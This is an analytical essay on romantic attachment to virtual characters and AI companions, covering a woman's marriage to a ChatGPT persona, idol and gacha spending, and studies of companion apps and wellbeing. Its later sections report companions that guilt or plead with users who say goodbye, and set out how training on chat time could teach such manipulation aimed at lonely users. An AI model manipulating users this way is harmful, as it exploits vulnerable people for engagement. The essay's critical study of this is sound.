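Yurina Noguchi, a 32-year-old call centre operator, married a character who could reply to her. Early reports such as Rakshika's *Yes, AI do* (2025) called her "Ms Kano", and she later gave Reuters her real name. She had asked ChatGPT whether it knew Klaus, a video game character, and through trial and error got it to talk like him. She developed her own version of the character, named Lune Klaus Verdure. They began "dating", and he proposed.

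Reuters photographed the ceremony in Okayama in October 2025. Noguchi wore augmented-reality glasses and faced a phone on a small easel. She had given Klaus no voice, so a specialist in such weddings read out his vows, which ended, "you taught me love, Yurina." Kondo's Miku had only a few stock replies, but ChatGPT composed these vows for Noguchi in particular, which makes it easier to believe that somebody meant them.

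Noguchi says she had borderline personality disorder, and that neither doctors nor time off work had stopped her emotional outbursts and her impulses to harm herself. She says both have stopped since she met Klaus. Her ChatGPT use peaked at more than ten hours a day, and she has cut it to less than two. She has also told Klaus not to indulge her. He once said she could easily take time off work, and she asked him not to say such things. Now he discourages her when she wants to skip work.

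Ichiyo Habuchi, a sociologist at Hirosaki University, told Reuters that relationships with AI need no patience because the AI supplies exactly the communication a person wants. Noguchi rejects this description of her marriage, though it does seem to fit the earlier Klaus, who approved of days off. She improved him by making him less agreeable. Shigeo Kawashima, who studies AI ethics at Aoyama Gakuin University, thinks this kind of awareness makes such use beneficial. If he is right, the people who most need comfort may also have the most trouble setting the limits that make it safe.

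Noguchi isn't a clear example of someone who turned to AI only after other people had gone. In the Reuters account, she consulted ChatGPT about a difficult relationship with her fiancé, took its advice and then decided to leave him. The advice may have been excellent, but ChatGPT had a part in ending a human relationship before she used it for a virtual one. Pinugu's column instead describes a woman of the same age, apparently Noguchi, turning to ChatGPT after a breakup.

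### How much these cases can prove

One good outcome is enough to show that loving a character can benefit someone, so the cases of Kondo and Noguchi refute the claim that it always makes a life worse. Kondo kept his job, took up a law degree and has stayed attached to Miku for well over a decade. Noguchi's experience is much more recent, but if her account is accurate, she is safer than she was.

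These cases don't show how often people benefit. Reporters find people like these because they hold weddings, and people tend to hold weddings when they are happy. Someone who talked to a chatbot for ten hours a day, lost a job over it and deleted the app would have no such event for reporters to cover. Yasuyuki Sakurai, a wedding planner, told Reuters that he handles about one marriage to a virtual character a month. We can't learn from his clients or from the 3,708 applicants for Gatebox certificates how many people loved a character and regretted it.

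Committed people also have reasons to give a favourable account. Kondo leads a campaign for acceptance, and Noguchi has faced what she calls "cruel words" online. If either admitted to doubts, critics could use them as evidence against such relationships. Their defenders can fairly answer that researchers also rely on husbands and wives to say whether they are happy, and that fear of ridicule must keep some contented people quiet. It is better to look for facts that other people could check. Nobody can verify Noguchi's statement to Reuters that after meeting Klaus "the smell of flowers was wonderful", but her chat history would show whether she had really cut her hours.

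### Consent to a character that a company can change

Even a user who knows that the partner is fictional has agreed only to the fiction as it was at the time. A novel stays as its author wrote it, but a company can change a chatbot's manner overnight or move its most affectionate features to a more expensive plan. *Falling in Love With a Chatbot* (2026), a commentary in Psychiatric Times by the psychiatrist Allen Frances and a co-author, notes that many users report grief when they lose a partner to a paywall or a changed feature. It adds that no long-term data exist on the psychological harms.

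When a company changes a character, it does so for thousands of users at once, often for commercial reasons it doesn't disclose, and complaining to the character achieves nothing. Human partners also change without each other's advance consent, but they change for their own reasons and can argue with each other about them.

A stronger reply is that the character may not depend on the product. The manga scholar Gō Itō argues that fans can separate certain characters from any particular story, and Galbraith uses this idea to explain how people take a favourite character from a series and make their own comics, figures and costumes. Kondo did something similar when he moved from songs to a capsule and then to dolls. Reuters met a 41-year-old office worker who had married a character he invented. He sometimes texts her through an AI chat, which he calls a supplement, but says he mostly talks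 to her in his head. An update could spoil the texts, but he could still talk to her that way. Noguchi has more to lose, because much of what she loves in Klaus is the way he answers her, and OpenAI controls the model that writes his answers.

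## The view that the harm comes from how intimacy is sold

Supporters of the third view of virtual intimacy think that attachment to a character is neither good nor bad in itself, but that it becomes dangerous when the seller earns more as the attached person becomes needier. On this view, Noguchi would have less to fear from an update to Klaus if OpenAI's income depended on how well she was doing.

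Two women might love the same character equally. One bought a game for 6,000 yen and replays it whenever she likes. The other pays for each new scene, and pays most in the weeks when she feels worst. Yamada would worry about both women, since either might stop looking for a partner, and Honda would probably be happy for both. On the third view, only the second woman has a problem, because a company profits from her bad weeks and may be able to cause more of them.

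People can hold this view and still think the products do some good. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) cite their own earlier finding that AI companions can ease loneliness, and show that several popular ones pressure users who try to leave. In *Interpersonalized Affordances*, Eom and Renner (2026) interviewed 20 users of AI companions and found no single path towards dependence. Some came to rely on the companion more, some kept their use steady and others drifted away. All 20 came from Reddit forums, most of them for AI companionship, so we can't infer from the interviews how common each path is, but they are evidence against the idea that such attachments always deepen.

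### Selling closeness to idols

Japanese idol companies were charging for closeness long before chatbots. In the older method, described by NLI Research Institute (2022), fans bought CDs and photo books partly to support the singer and partly because a CD might include a ticket to shake her hand or pose for a photo with her. Fans had no musical reason to buy a second copy of the same CD, but it could get them a second meeting. The economist Nariyasu Yamasawa notes in *推し活をめぐる陰と陽* (2026) that companies also release one song with several covers, and some fans collect them all.

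With livestreaming, fans no longer need to buy a disc. They can tip performers during a broadcast, a practice called *nagesen* in Japanese, by buying points from the platform and exchanging them for a digital item to send. Zhao, Diep and colleagues (2025), in *Who Reaps All the Superchats?*, explain how this works for virtual YouTubers, virtual idols who stream live. A fan can pay between 1 and 500 dollars for a "Superchat", a message that stays highlighted for longer the more it costs. Fans can also buy a monthly membership, which includes special emojis, members-only streams and a badge showing how long they have belonged.

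Fans tip in front of other fans. Ryo Hirose, a researcher at the NLI Research Institute, argues in *推し活がはらむ「負」の側面* ("The Negative Side of Supporting an Oshi") that rivalry among fans drives up spending. They compete for scarce concert seats and handshake tickets, and to show how much they care. They also need each other for news and company, so it is hard to avoid the competition by staying away from other fans.

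Romance probably makes all of this more effective, though none of it requires romance. In Japanese fan slang, someone with romantic feelings for an oshi is *gachikoi*, roughly "seriously in love". Ordinary fans send highlighted messages for fun, but a *gachikoi* fan may see one as his only chance that day to get his oshi to notice him. Host clubs, where male staff court women who buy expensive drinks, depend on similar hopes.

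### Paying for a random draw

Many phone games sell their best items by *gacha*, a random draw named after capsule-toy machines. The player pays without knowing what she will get. In a romance game, the prize might be a rare picture of the man she is courting, or a new scene with him. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) found the same method in Linky, an AI companion app from Singapore, which lets users spend its in-app currency on draws for cards of varying rarity.

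Random draws can be expensive. Suppose each draw costs 300 yen and has a 1% chance of producing the card a player wants. On average she will need 100 draws, which cost 30,000 yen. But about 37% of players will still not have the card after 100 draws, and one in twenty will have to pay roughly 90,000 yen or more to get it. The maker doesn't need to find out who is vulnerable, because who faces the large bills depends on chance, and who keeps paying depends partly on attachment. A player who loves the character has a stronger reason to continue than one who merely likes the artwork and may give up after ten draws.

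A maker can limit how much a player spends to get the card by guaranteeing it after a certain number of draws, and Japan's consumer agency ruled against one form of random-draw sale in 2012. Research on who pays for draws in romance games in particular seems to be scarce. The arithmetic shows how a few players could run up large bills, but not how many do, or how many of those are lonely.

### Who spends, and whether it hurts them

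About a third of people in Japan have an oshi, according to a 2024 report by the advertising company Hakuhodo, which surveyed 1,380 people aged 10 to 69. Tsuchiya and Tanaka cite the report in *若年者の「推し活」における消費行動* (2025), a paper on young fans' spending. More than 80% of teenage girls had an oshi, as did just under 60% of women in their twenties. The psychiatrist Toru Kumashiro writes in *推しによるナルシシズム充足の現代的な意義と課題* (2025) that fans in the Hakuhodo report spent an average of 37.4% of their disposable income on their oshi.

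This is less alarming than it sounds because many of these fans are young, and a schoolgirl can spend a third of her pocket money without going short of food. In a radio station's survey of 669 young listeners, more than half spent between 5,000 and 30,000 yen a month (NLI Research Institute, 2024). The lower amount is ordinary for a hobby, but a student with a part-time job might have to give up other things to spend the higher one.

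Spending on virtual idols comes from a small part of the audience. Zhao and colleagues analysed over a million hours of streams by 1,923 virtual YouTubers around the world. About 8% of the 6.75 million people who wrote in the chat ever sent a paid message, and a few of those who paid gave far more than the rest. The Gini coefficient for their payments, which is 0 if everyone pays the same and 1 if one person pays everything, ranged from about 0.6 to 0.9.

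If sellers do cause harm, we might expect to find it among these heavy payers. But the chat records don't include anyone's salary or debts, and someone on a low income may regret sending 50 dollars more than a well-paid engineer regrets sending 500. To find people hurt by their spending, researchers would need to compare what fans pay with what they can afford.

In *「推し」活動が人の健康に及ぼす影響* (2023), an online survey with 172 responses, about three quarters of respondents felt that their health and self-esteem had improved since they began supporting an oshi. Those who put a fair amount of time or money into it reported larger benefits. This is some evidence against treating all spending as a symptom, though fans who had ended up in debt and quit may well have been missing from the sample. There is also little research on the subject. The review *日本における「推し活」がもたらす精神的影響* searched a large Japanese database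 for work on oshi support and health and found 20 papers, only 3 of which dealt with psychological effects.

Shiga and Yoshigi, in *現代に潜む推し活依存* ("Oshi Dependence Hidden in Modern Life"), looked for fans who had lost control. They gave 277 university students eight yes-or-no questions, adapted from a screening test for internet addiction, and counted five or more yes answers as possible dependence. By this measure, 72 students, or 26%, might have been dependent. These students were lonelier than the others by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, a small difference. The share who might have been dependent rose with the time spent on an oshi, from 12% of students who spent less than an hour a day to 39% of those who spent three or four hours.

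The possibly dependent students did not spend significantly more money. This fits poorly with the third view, which would lead one to expect fans who had lost control to spend the most. Students may simply have too little money for a difference to show. It also matters what the seller charges for, because an idol company, unlike an app that runs advertising, earns little from a fan who watches old videos for four hours.

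In *現代青年の対人関係のあり方が推しとの関係性に及ぼす影響* (2023), Takano and Okuno surveyed 208 students who had or had once had an oshi. Students with more social worries tended to be more fervent about the oshi, but those who felt uneasy in groups tended to put the oshi in a separate world and want no relationship. Romantic feelings were stronger among students who thought of love as important and mutual. Takano and Okuno warn that worries about people could lead to dependence on an oshi, but their survey measured neither dependence nor spending, so it shows at most who is fervent.

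### Love and spending in Mystic Messenger

*Mystic Messenger* is a 2016 dating simulation that looks like a messaging app. Its story runs in real time over 11 days, with a chatroom opening every two or three hours. Players who miss a conversation can buy it back with a currency called "hourglasses". The game is free but sells extra scenes as well as missed conversations, so it should be a good place to find lonely players paying for affection.

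*Yearning for Love*, by Buhleier, Engelstätter and Tafreschi, surveyed 402 women who played the game. It measured each woman's love for her favourite character and her "romantic loneliness", meaning how much she lacked and longed for a partner. The correlation between the two was −0.048, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The paper's summary overstates this as a weak negative relationship. Women with partners loved their characters about as much as single women did, with averages of 5.23 and 5.21 on a seven-point scale.

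Love did not significantly predict whether a woman had ever paid, either (the correlation was 0.064). Lonelier women were slightly less likely to have paid (−0.133), the opposite of what the researchers expected. This correlation accounts for under 2% of the variation, but it is still surprising because the review *Consumer loneliness* associates loneliness with impulsive buying. Buhleier and colleagues suggest that women with partners pay for convenience, so that they can catch up on the game without ignoring their partners.

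The results change when we compare payers by how much they spent. Women who had spent 150 dollars or more loved their character more than those who had spent between 5 and 150 dollars, by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 points on the seven-point scale. Women who had spent 50 to 150 dollars were lonelier than those who had spent less than 5. So feelings may have little to do with whether a player pays and more to do with how much. This fits the idea that the risk lies with a small group, but the average player had played for about two years, and spending 150 dollars over that time is unlikely to ruin anyone financially.

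These women came from fan groups on Reddit, Facebook and a similar site. Two thirds described themselves as Caucasian and 15% as Asian, so the results may not hold for players in Japan. A single survey also can't show whether love led to spending, because the women who paid most also saw the most scenes, and the extra scenes could have made them fonder of the character.

In *虛擬偶像價值之探究*, Liu and colleagues collected 555 questionnaires in Taiwan about PLAVE, a virtual boy band, and found that people who felt more romance towards the group also bought more. Buhleier and colleagues had expected the same connection in their own study. Liu's paper presents it as a marketing opportunity. The two studies' results may differ because of what is on sale. A devoted *Mystic Messenger* player can earn hourglasses by joining the daily chats, so she can show her love without paying. If so, a company can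 weaken the link between love and spending by offering a way to keep the relationship going without paying.

### How a companion could learn to prolong a goodbye

A company can end up exploiting lonely users even if nobody there decides to. For example, a company might train an AI companion by reinforcement learning, a method in which the system tries different replies and training makes higher-scoring ones more likely. The score might be the number of minutes a user spends chatting.

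Suppose an AI companion has 100 users. When they say goodnight, it sometimes replies "Sleep well" and sometimes "Before you go, can I tell you something?" Eighty of them have a partner to get back to or just want to sleep, and they leave at once whichever reply they get. The other twenty are lonely, and the question keeps each of them chatting for another 15 minutes, or 300 minutes in total. If the question also irritates the eighty enough that each chats for a minute less the next day, the company loses 80 minutes but still gains 220 overall. Training the companion to maximize chat time therefore makes the question its usual reply, although most users dislike it.

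The problem gets worse if the system can tell users apart. People who chat at two in the morning and never mention a friend are more likely to stay, so the system may learn to ask them the question and say good night to everyone else, without anyone writing an instruction about loneliness. The eighty would have no reason to complain, and the company would gain the full 300 minutes. A company could also get the same result without reinforcement learning, by testing both goodbyes on its users and keeping the one that produces longer sessions.

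How far this goes depends partly on how long the company measures engagement. A companion trained on a score for one evening can learn only tricks that work that same evening. If the score covered a whole year, training would also reward anything that turned one of the eighty into one of the twenty, such as a lukewarm reply when a user mentions plans with a friend. Training on such distant results is harder because many other things affect whether someone is still chatting a year later, so real products are more likely to use the quick tricks.

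### Dark patterns in five companion apps

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make. *AI Companions* (July 2026), a policy briefing from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, reports 276 dark patterns in five popular apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi.

Rauh and colleagues recorded a researcher following a script in each app to sign up, try the free features, buy a subscription and cancel it. Two people examined most of the recordings separately and compared their notes. They found 87 cases of missing or misleading information, often about prices, and 100 cases in which the app's design steered or restricted the user's choice, for example with a large "subscribe" button and a tiny "X" for refusing. Another 89 cases fitted neither group.

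Many of these designs resemble those on shopping sites or in phone games, but others depend on the user's relationship with the character. Linky, Paradot and Replika assign a level to that bond, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy". Replika's character keeps a diary of what it "did" while the user was away, and some entries seem to invite the user to disclose more. Paradot notifies users that the character is forming memories, and users who tap to see the memories first get an offer to upgrade.

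The researcher also told each companion about plans to unsubscribe and delete the app. Most of the replies expressed sadness or asked for a reason. Nomi's included "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". This is close to the invented example, except that the goodbye is final. With only one reply from each app, we can't tell how often they respond this way.

The total of 276 is less informative than it looks, because a tiny "X" counts as much as a plea to stay. The annotators also disagreed on 12% of the cases in the miscellaneous group, often over when ordinary marketing becomes manipulation, and the apps may have changed since the recordings in November 2025. The briefing goes too far in treating these designs as sufficient evidence of the designers' intent, because the study's definition of a dark pattern disregards intent. But the study shows that all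 five companies used such designs, and that several delivered them through the character.

### What happens when users say goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested goodbyes on a larger scale. They had a language model play the user on six apps. It exchanged four messages with a companion and then said something like "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and counted a reply as emotionally manipulative if it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, demanded an answer, ignored the goodbye or described holding the user back.

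PolyBuzz did this in 59% of its replies and Talkie in 57%, followed by Replika (31%), Character.AI (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never did. The study's headline average of 37.4% excludes Flourish; including it would lower the average to about 31%. These rates come from simulated users in new conversations and may be different for someone who has used an app for a year.

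The study leaves open how these replies arise. A company might train its model for longer chats, as in the invented example, or write clinginess into a character's instructions. Users may also be responsible. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and users write many of the characters on such services. A user who invents a possessive boyfriend presumably wants the character to object when she leaves. This explanation fits Replika less well, because the company supplies the basic companion.

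De Freitas and colleagues tested the tactics in an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended in one of these ways and said how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table gives the averages from both experiments.

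| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint at one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complaint that it is too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Plea that the companion needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer. The hint worked best, and the paper's claim that manipulation raises engagement after a goodbye by up to 14 times is based on it, but it kept people for less than a minute and a half longer. People who got the hint stayed out of curiosity, and some of the others were angry enough to argue. Many people stayed to be polite. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In about three quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person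 said again that they wanted to leave.

The experiment shows that these replies can keep people in a conversation they have said they want to leave, but not that lonely people stay longest, which the invented example assumed. The participants were paid volunteers who had known the companion for 15 minutes. A follow-up with 1,160 people found that the hint worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after 15, so it seems to depend more on curiosity than on attachment. Someone who loves the companion might respond more strongly to the plea that it needs them, but these experiments were too short to test that.

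### Whether satisfied users could be worth more

A company could reply that it has good reasons not to treat its customers this way, because people who feel manipulated leave and warn their friends, and a happy subscriber may pay for years. The last column of the table partly supports this. People who read that the companion had grabbed the user's arm, or pleaded that it needed the user, were much more inclined to quit. They were also more inclined to criticize the app to others and to think the company deserved a lawsuit.

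A company's concern for its reputation protects users much less from the hint. The hint kept people longest, and although readers recognized it as more manipulative than a neutral reply, they apparently didn't mind much, since they were no more inclined to quit. A company that cared only about its reputation would therefore drop the crude tactics and keep the most effective one. De Freitas and colleagues also mention that companion apps lose many of their users in the long run. A company that expects most customers to leave soon has less to gain from treating them well.

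Subscriptions offer better protection, at least against long goodbyes. If the company in the invented example charged a flat fee and scored its companion by renewals, it would gain nothing from the extra 300 minutes, and it might lose some of the eighty irritated users. Training would probably remove the nightly question. But the same score would reward a companion that begged a user not to cancel, much as Nomi's did. The company also couldn't tell from a renewal whether the user was glad to have the companion or felt too guilty to leave it.

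All five companies in the Dublin audit also sold in-app currency on top of subscriptions, so they could earn more from a subscriber who kept coming back. Flourish is the most encouraging case, with no manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes. It is a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purposes include a social good as well as profit. When De Freitas and colleagues tested six apps, it was the only one without paid extras. Flourish shows that a companion can let users leave without manipulating them, but not that one would still do so if its maker sold paid extras.

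## Whether virtual romance draws people away from others

A companion that lets its users leave politely could still reduce their contact with other people. Someone who spends two contented hours a night with a virtual partner has two fewer hours for other people, and may also come to want their company less. Losing human contact in either way is called displacement. Virtual romance could also have the opposite effect by serving as practice. A shy player who has rehearsed asking a character out may find it easier to ask out a real person.

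In an interview for Stieg's *Loving a Fake Person* (2022), the psychologist Mayu Koike said that players want to practise a relationship with a virtual partner before they commit to a human one, and that the technology might help people who are anxious about dating. Her own studies come closest to testing this view directly, but they support it less than the publicity about them suggests.

### Why students want to play

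Koike, Loughnan and colleagues (2020), in *What factors attract people to play romantic video games?*, first studied 43 students at Doshisha University in Kyoto, who watched a short video about *LovePlus* and rated how much they wanted to play it. The researchers expected the game to appeal most to students who were lonely, dissatisfied with life or low in self-esteem, but none of these traits was significantly related to wanting to play. The sample was small, and the 25 women in it had to answer as if they were male players.

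In the second study, 281 students watched an advertisement for a romance game aimed at their own gender. Most were not tempted, and the average wish to play was 24 out of 100. Lonelier students were slightly keener this time, but the correlation was only 0.13, so loneliness accounted for less than 2% of the variation in how much students wanted to play.

Both groups rated how much a character's voice and touch matter in such games, from 1 to 7. Voice scored 5.6 in the first study and 5.0 in the second, and touch scored 4.2 and 4.1. The researchers conclude that both are important, but they tested the first study's ratings against a midpoint of 3.5, when the midpoint of the scale is 4. Measured against 4, voice still clearly matters to these students, but their ratings of touch are too close to neutral to show that touch is important.

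Koike and colleagues also name two reasons for wanting to play: to develop social skills and to relieve bad feelings. The first would fit the idea of practice, but it was measured by asking students whether they thought romance games build confidence, social skills and skills for real romance. Most doubted it, with an average answer of 2.9 out of 7. Those who doubted it less did want to play more (a correlation of 0.28). Wanting to play was more strongly correlated (0.37) with expecting the games to make them happy, reduce their stress or let them feel a fantasy love.

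Students who expected the games to make them feel good also tended to see them as training, so the researchers used a regression to estimate what each factor added when the others were held constant. Only expected good feelings and the importance of voice still predicted a wish to play. Loneliness and belief in the games as training were not significant predictors. These students seem to have been attracted by the prospect of a pleasant time, but they had only watched advertisements, and people who play for years may have other reasons.

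### Half an hour with a virtual boyfriend

For *Virtually in love*, Koike, Loughnan and Stanton (2023) ran three laboratory studies in which heterosexual women spent about 35 minutes playing the first two episodes of a romance game on their phones. In the first, 61 women played *Castaway*, by the Japanese company Voltage, in which the heroine is stranded on an island and flirts with a man called Clyde. In the second, 104 women played *Choices*, an American game set at a university, with a character called Chris. In the third, 78 single women played *Choices* and then met a real man.

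The researchers studied the effects of romantic anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to a non-human partner in a romantic setting. After playing, each woman rated how human the character seemed, for instance whether he could understand other people's feelings. She also rated how authentic the relationship felt, including whether he had cared for her, and how much she would want to date him if he were real. She reported her mood before and after the game.

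Women who saw the character as more human felt that the relationship was more authentic. Those who felt it was more authentic were more inclined to want him as a boyfriend, and their positive mood changed more favourably. With all 243 women combined, a woman who was one standard deviation above average in seeing him as human was typically 0.43 standard deviations above average in how authentic she felt the relationship was. One standard deviation more of authenticity went with 0.52 standard deviations more desire for him as a boyfriend and a change in positive mood that was 0.34 standard deviations more favourable.

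Authenticity seems to be the important step. The plain correlation between seeing the character as human and the change in positive mood was close to zero in every study (0.03, 0.07 and −0.03). Finding Chris lifelike apparently did not improve a woman's mood unless she also felt that something had happened between them. Having a boyfriend made no difference to any link in the path, which fits poorly with the idea that virtual romance works mainly as a substitute.

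The order of the steps in the paper's proposed path is less certain. The women rated the character, the relationship and their final mood in one sitting, so a woman who enjoyed the story might have rated all three generously. When the researchers swapped the first two steps, the path explained mood less well. This mildly supports their order, but a good mood could still have made the relationship feel authentic, or a trait they did not measure could have affected all three ratings.

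### The mood boost

Press accounts took these results to mean that virtual romance cheers people up. Stieg called the "mood-boost" reason enough to study such games. Hiroshima University, where Koike worked, announced that in-game romance lifts players' spirits and improves their real-life social skills. But in the paper's own data, average mood worsened after play. The table gives the change from before to after play, on a scale from 1 to 5.

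| Study | Women | Game | Change in positive mood | Change in negative mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 61 | *Castaway* | −0.26 | −0.29 |
| Second | 104 | *Choices* | −0.13 | −0.36 |
| Third | 78, all single | *Choices* | −0.13 | −0.15 |

Positive mood fell a little in all three studies. Chance would seldom produce falls as large as the first two, given how much the women varied, but it could more easily produce the third. Koike and colleagues report an increase in positive mood, but they mean that women who felt a more authentic relationship did better than those who did not. Judging from the correlations in the paper, a woman probably had to rate the relationship about one point above average on a seven-point scale to finish as cheerful as she started.

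Negative mood also fell, mostly by more than positive mood did. The women ended up less excited but also less stressed, as they might after half an hour of any quiet activity. We can't tell whether Chris had anything to do with it, because the studies had no control group, such as women who spent the same time on a puzzle game.

The women also differed from the people this research is often used to explain. All of them were native or proficient speakers of English, about two thirds identified as Caucasian, and none had played the game before. The researchers chose the boyfriend for them, whereas someone who has lived with a character for three years picked him herself, and may well have tried several others who didn't appeal to her.

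### Meeting a real man

Only the third study tested how participants interacted with another person. After playing, each of the 78 single women talked for about five minutes with an attractive man who was working for the researchers. He asked her to describe her ideal holiday. Two people who did not know the hypotheses watched the recordings and rated how flirtatious, happy and relaxed each woman was, and the researchers combined these ratings into one score.

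Koike and her co-authors found that none of their measures predicted how a woman behaved with the man, including how human the character seemed, how authentic the relationship felt, how much she wanted the character and how her mood had changed. They had expected women who felt more for the character to flirt more with the man. If virtual romance displaces the real kind, those women might instead have flirted less, because they had just had the pleasant part of a romance.

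Koike and colleagues say that playing romance games did not predict behaviour, but every woman in the study had played one. The study compared the women by how taken they were with the character, so it could not have detected whether the game made all 78 of them a little bolder or a little colder. The sample was also small enough that the study could have missed a modest effect, and the two raters agreed only moderately about what they saw.

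Both hypotheses also concern longer periods than the next five minutes, since practice usually takes many attempts and Turkle's worry is about people who have grown used to undemanding company over a long time. The study is evidence against a crude version of each, in which virtual romance immediately increases or decreases a woman's interest in men. None of the three studies measured whether anyone's social skills had improved, so they don't support Hiroshima University's claim about those skills.

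Koike and her colleagues suggest that a more realistic partner might have a stronger effect than these nearly static cartoons. They base this on research in which realistic violence in games appears to predict aggression better than cartoon violence does, but they also cite several recent studies that found no causal link between violent games and aggression.

### Who stays single in Japan

If virtual partners were displacing human ones on a large scale, there ought to be some trace of it in Japan's population statistics. The best source is the National Fertility Survey, in which a government institute asks a nationally representative sample about marriage and relationships every few years. In *The herbivore’s dilemma* (2020), Ghaznavi, Sakamoto and colleagues analysed the rounds from 1987 to 2015. ("Herbivore" is Japanese slang for a young adult, usually a man, who does not pursue sex or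 romance.)

In 1992, 27.4% of women and 40.3% of men aged 18 to 39 were single, meaning neither married nor in a relationship with someone of the opposite sex. By 2015 the shares had risen to 40.7% and 50.8%. Most of the change came from a decline in marriage, which unmarried relationships did not offset. The share of women who were married fell from 57.7% to 42.9%, while the share who were unmarried but had a partner rose from 14.9% to 16.3%. Among men, the share who were unmarried but had a partner fell from 14.6% to 13.6%.

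The timing doesn't suggest that games were the main cause. Singlehood was already rising before *LovePlus* and smartphones existed, and it rose more among women, although men were the main customers for dating simulations in the early part of the period. *Trends in heterosexual inexperience among young adults in Japan* (2019), by Ghaznavi, Sakamoto and colleagues, reports that the share of men aged 20 to 24 who had never had sex with a woman fell from 41.9% in 1987 to 34.2% in 2002, a period that included the peak of dating simulations for men. The share then rose to 46.6% by 2015, while smartphone games were spreading along with many other things.

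The number of players also limits how much the games could explain. Galbraith put the devoted buyers of erotic computer games at 300,000 at most, and Japan had about 16.9 million men aged 18 to 39 in 2010. Even if all of those buyers were men of that age who would otherwise have had partners, they would account for less than two points of the ten-point rise in single men. This leaves out people who played other romance games or loved an idol, so the true figure could be higher. But virtual romance could have been a leading cause of singlehood before 2015 only if there were a very large number of uncounted devoted players.

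Work and money are much more strongly linked to sexual inexperience. Ghaznavi and colleagues found that among men aged 25 to 39 in 2010, the odds of having no heterosexual experience were 3.8 times as high for part-time and temporary workers as for regular employees, and 7.9 times as high for the unemployed. (The odds are the number of men without experience divided by the number with it.) The odds for men who earned 5 to 8 million yen a year were about a tenth of those for men who earned less than 1 million. Unemployed women were more likely than employed women to have had heterosexual experience, probably because many of them were housewives.

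Interest in a relationship differs in similar ways. In 2015 about half of single people said they had no interest in one. Regular jobs were held by 43% of uninterested single men, 53% of interested single men and 86% of married men. Yet about two thirds of both uninterested women and uninterested men said they wished to marry at some point. People who report no interest therefore often seem to mean "not now" or "not as things are", which fits Yamada's economic account of why people give up on dating.

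This doesn't prove that poor job prospects keep men single. Ill health or severe shyness can make it hard to find either a job or a girlfriend, and a man who plays games all night may do badly at work. More importantly, neither analysis includes data on games or characters. In the 2010 panel that Yamada quoted, the Cabinet Office did ask about love for characters, but it didn't follow the members to see who later found a partner. The fertility data also end in 2015, too early to show any effect of chatbots.

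### Companionship on Character.AI

In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of the chatbot platform Character.AI who had used it for more than a month and talked to at least three characters. They measured wellbeing by averaging answers to six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging. Of these users, 244 also donated their chat histories.

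Only 11.8% said companionship was their main reason for using the service, but 51.1% used terms such as "friend" or "partner" when asked to describe their relationship with their favourite chatbot in their own words. The share who described it as a romance was also 11.8%, so most of what follows concerns companionship in general.

People who came mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing than people who came for entertainment, curiosity or practical help. The gap was 0.47 points, as large as the gap between single and partnered users in the same analysis. It was smaller but still significant when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions (0.32) or from the donated chats (0.27).

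Among users as a whole, more intense use, measured by emotional connection and daily habit as well as hours, went with *higher* wellbeing. Wellbeing rose by about 0.29 points for each unit of intensity among people who came for reasons other than companionship, but stayed nearly flat among those who came for companionship. The gap between the two groups therefore widens with heavier use, mainly because the heavy users who came for other reasons were doing well. Zhang and colleagues present the combined result under the heading that the more intense the companionship use, the lower the wellbeing, which their numbers don't quite show.

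Confiding in the chatbot had a clearer connection with low wellbeing. Companionship users who were more willing to share personal matters reported being worse off, while for the rest it made little difference. In the donated chats, 18% of the conversations with a lot of personal disclosure touched on suicidal thoughts and 61% on emotional distress. People in that state would score low on wellbeing whatever they were typing into. (This pattern, like the one for intensity, was significant only when people themselves named companionship as their main reason.)

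### Whether friends offline make a difference

Zhang and her colleagues also asked how many relatives and friends each person could talk to about private matters. People with fewer confidants were more likely to use chatbots for companionship and more willing to disclose things to them, though they did not use chatbots more intensely. We would expect this if people turn to chatbots to make up for a lack of company.

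The link between using chatbots for companionship and lower wellbeing was about the same however many confidants a person had, with no significant difference on any of the three measures. If chatbots made up for a lack of confidants, the link should have been weaker or reversed among people with few of them. Contrary to the paper's summary, the results also don't show that companionship use was worse for isolated people.

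In the paper's regression, intense chatbot use went with better wellbeing, especially among people with few confidants. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reported nearly the reverse, that intense use went with poor wellbeing among people with small social networks. The benefit of having many confidants was somewhat smaller for people who used chatbots intensely. This could mean that chatbots distract people from good friends, or that people who become absorbed in a chatbot despite having plenty of friends have troubles that friends aren't solving.

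The number of confidants people had was far more strongly related to their wellbeing than anything about their chatbot use. Accounting for this number, in an analysis that left out intensity, shrank the wellbeing gap for people who used chatbots for companionship from 0.47 to 0.22. Much of the original gap may therefore have reflected the kind of people who seek companionship from a chatbot. The wellbeing score includes questions on support, belonging and loneliness, so people with few confidants were bound to score lower on it.

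### Why the correlations fit either direction

Suppose wellbeing is measured from 1 to 7, and people who seek out a companion start at 3 while everyone else is at 4.5. If the companion raises them to 3.5, a survey will show companion users one point below everyone else. The survey would show the same gap if they had started at 4 and the companion had lowered them to 3.5. The gap could also appear if the companion had no effect, and a bereavement or an illness had both lowered users' wellbeing and kept them at home with a phone.

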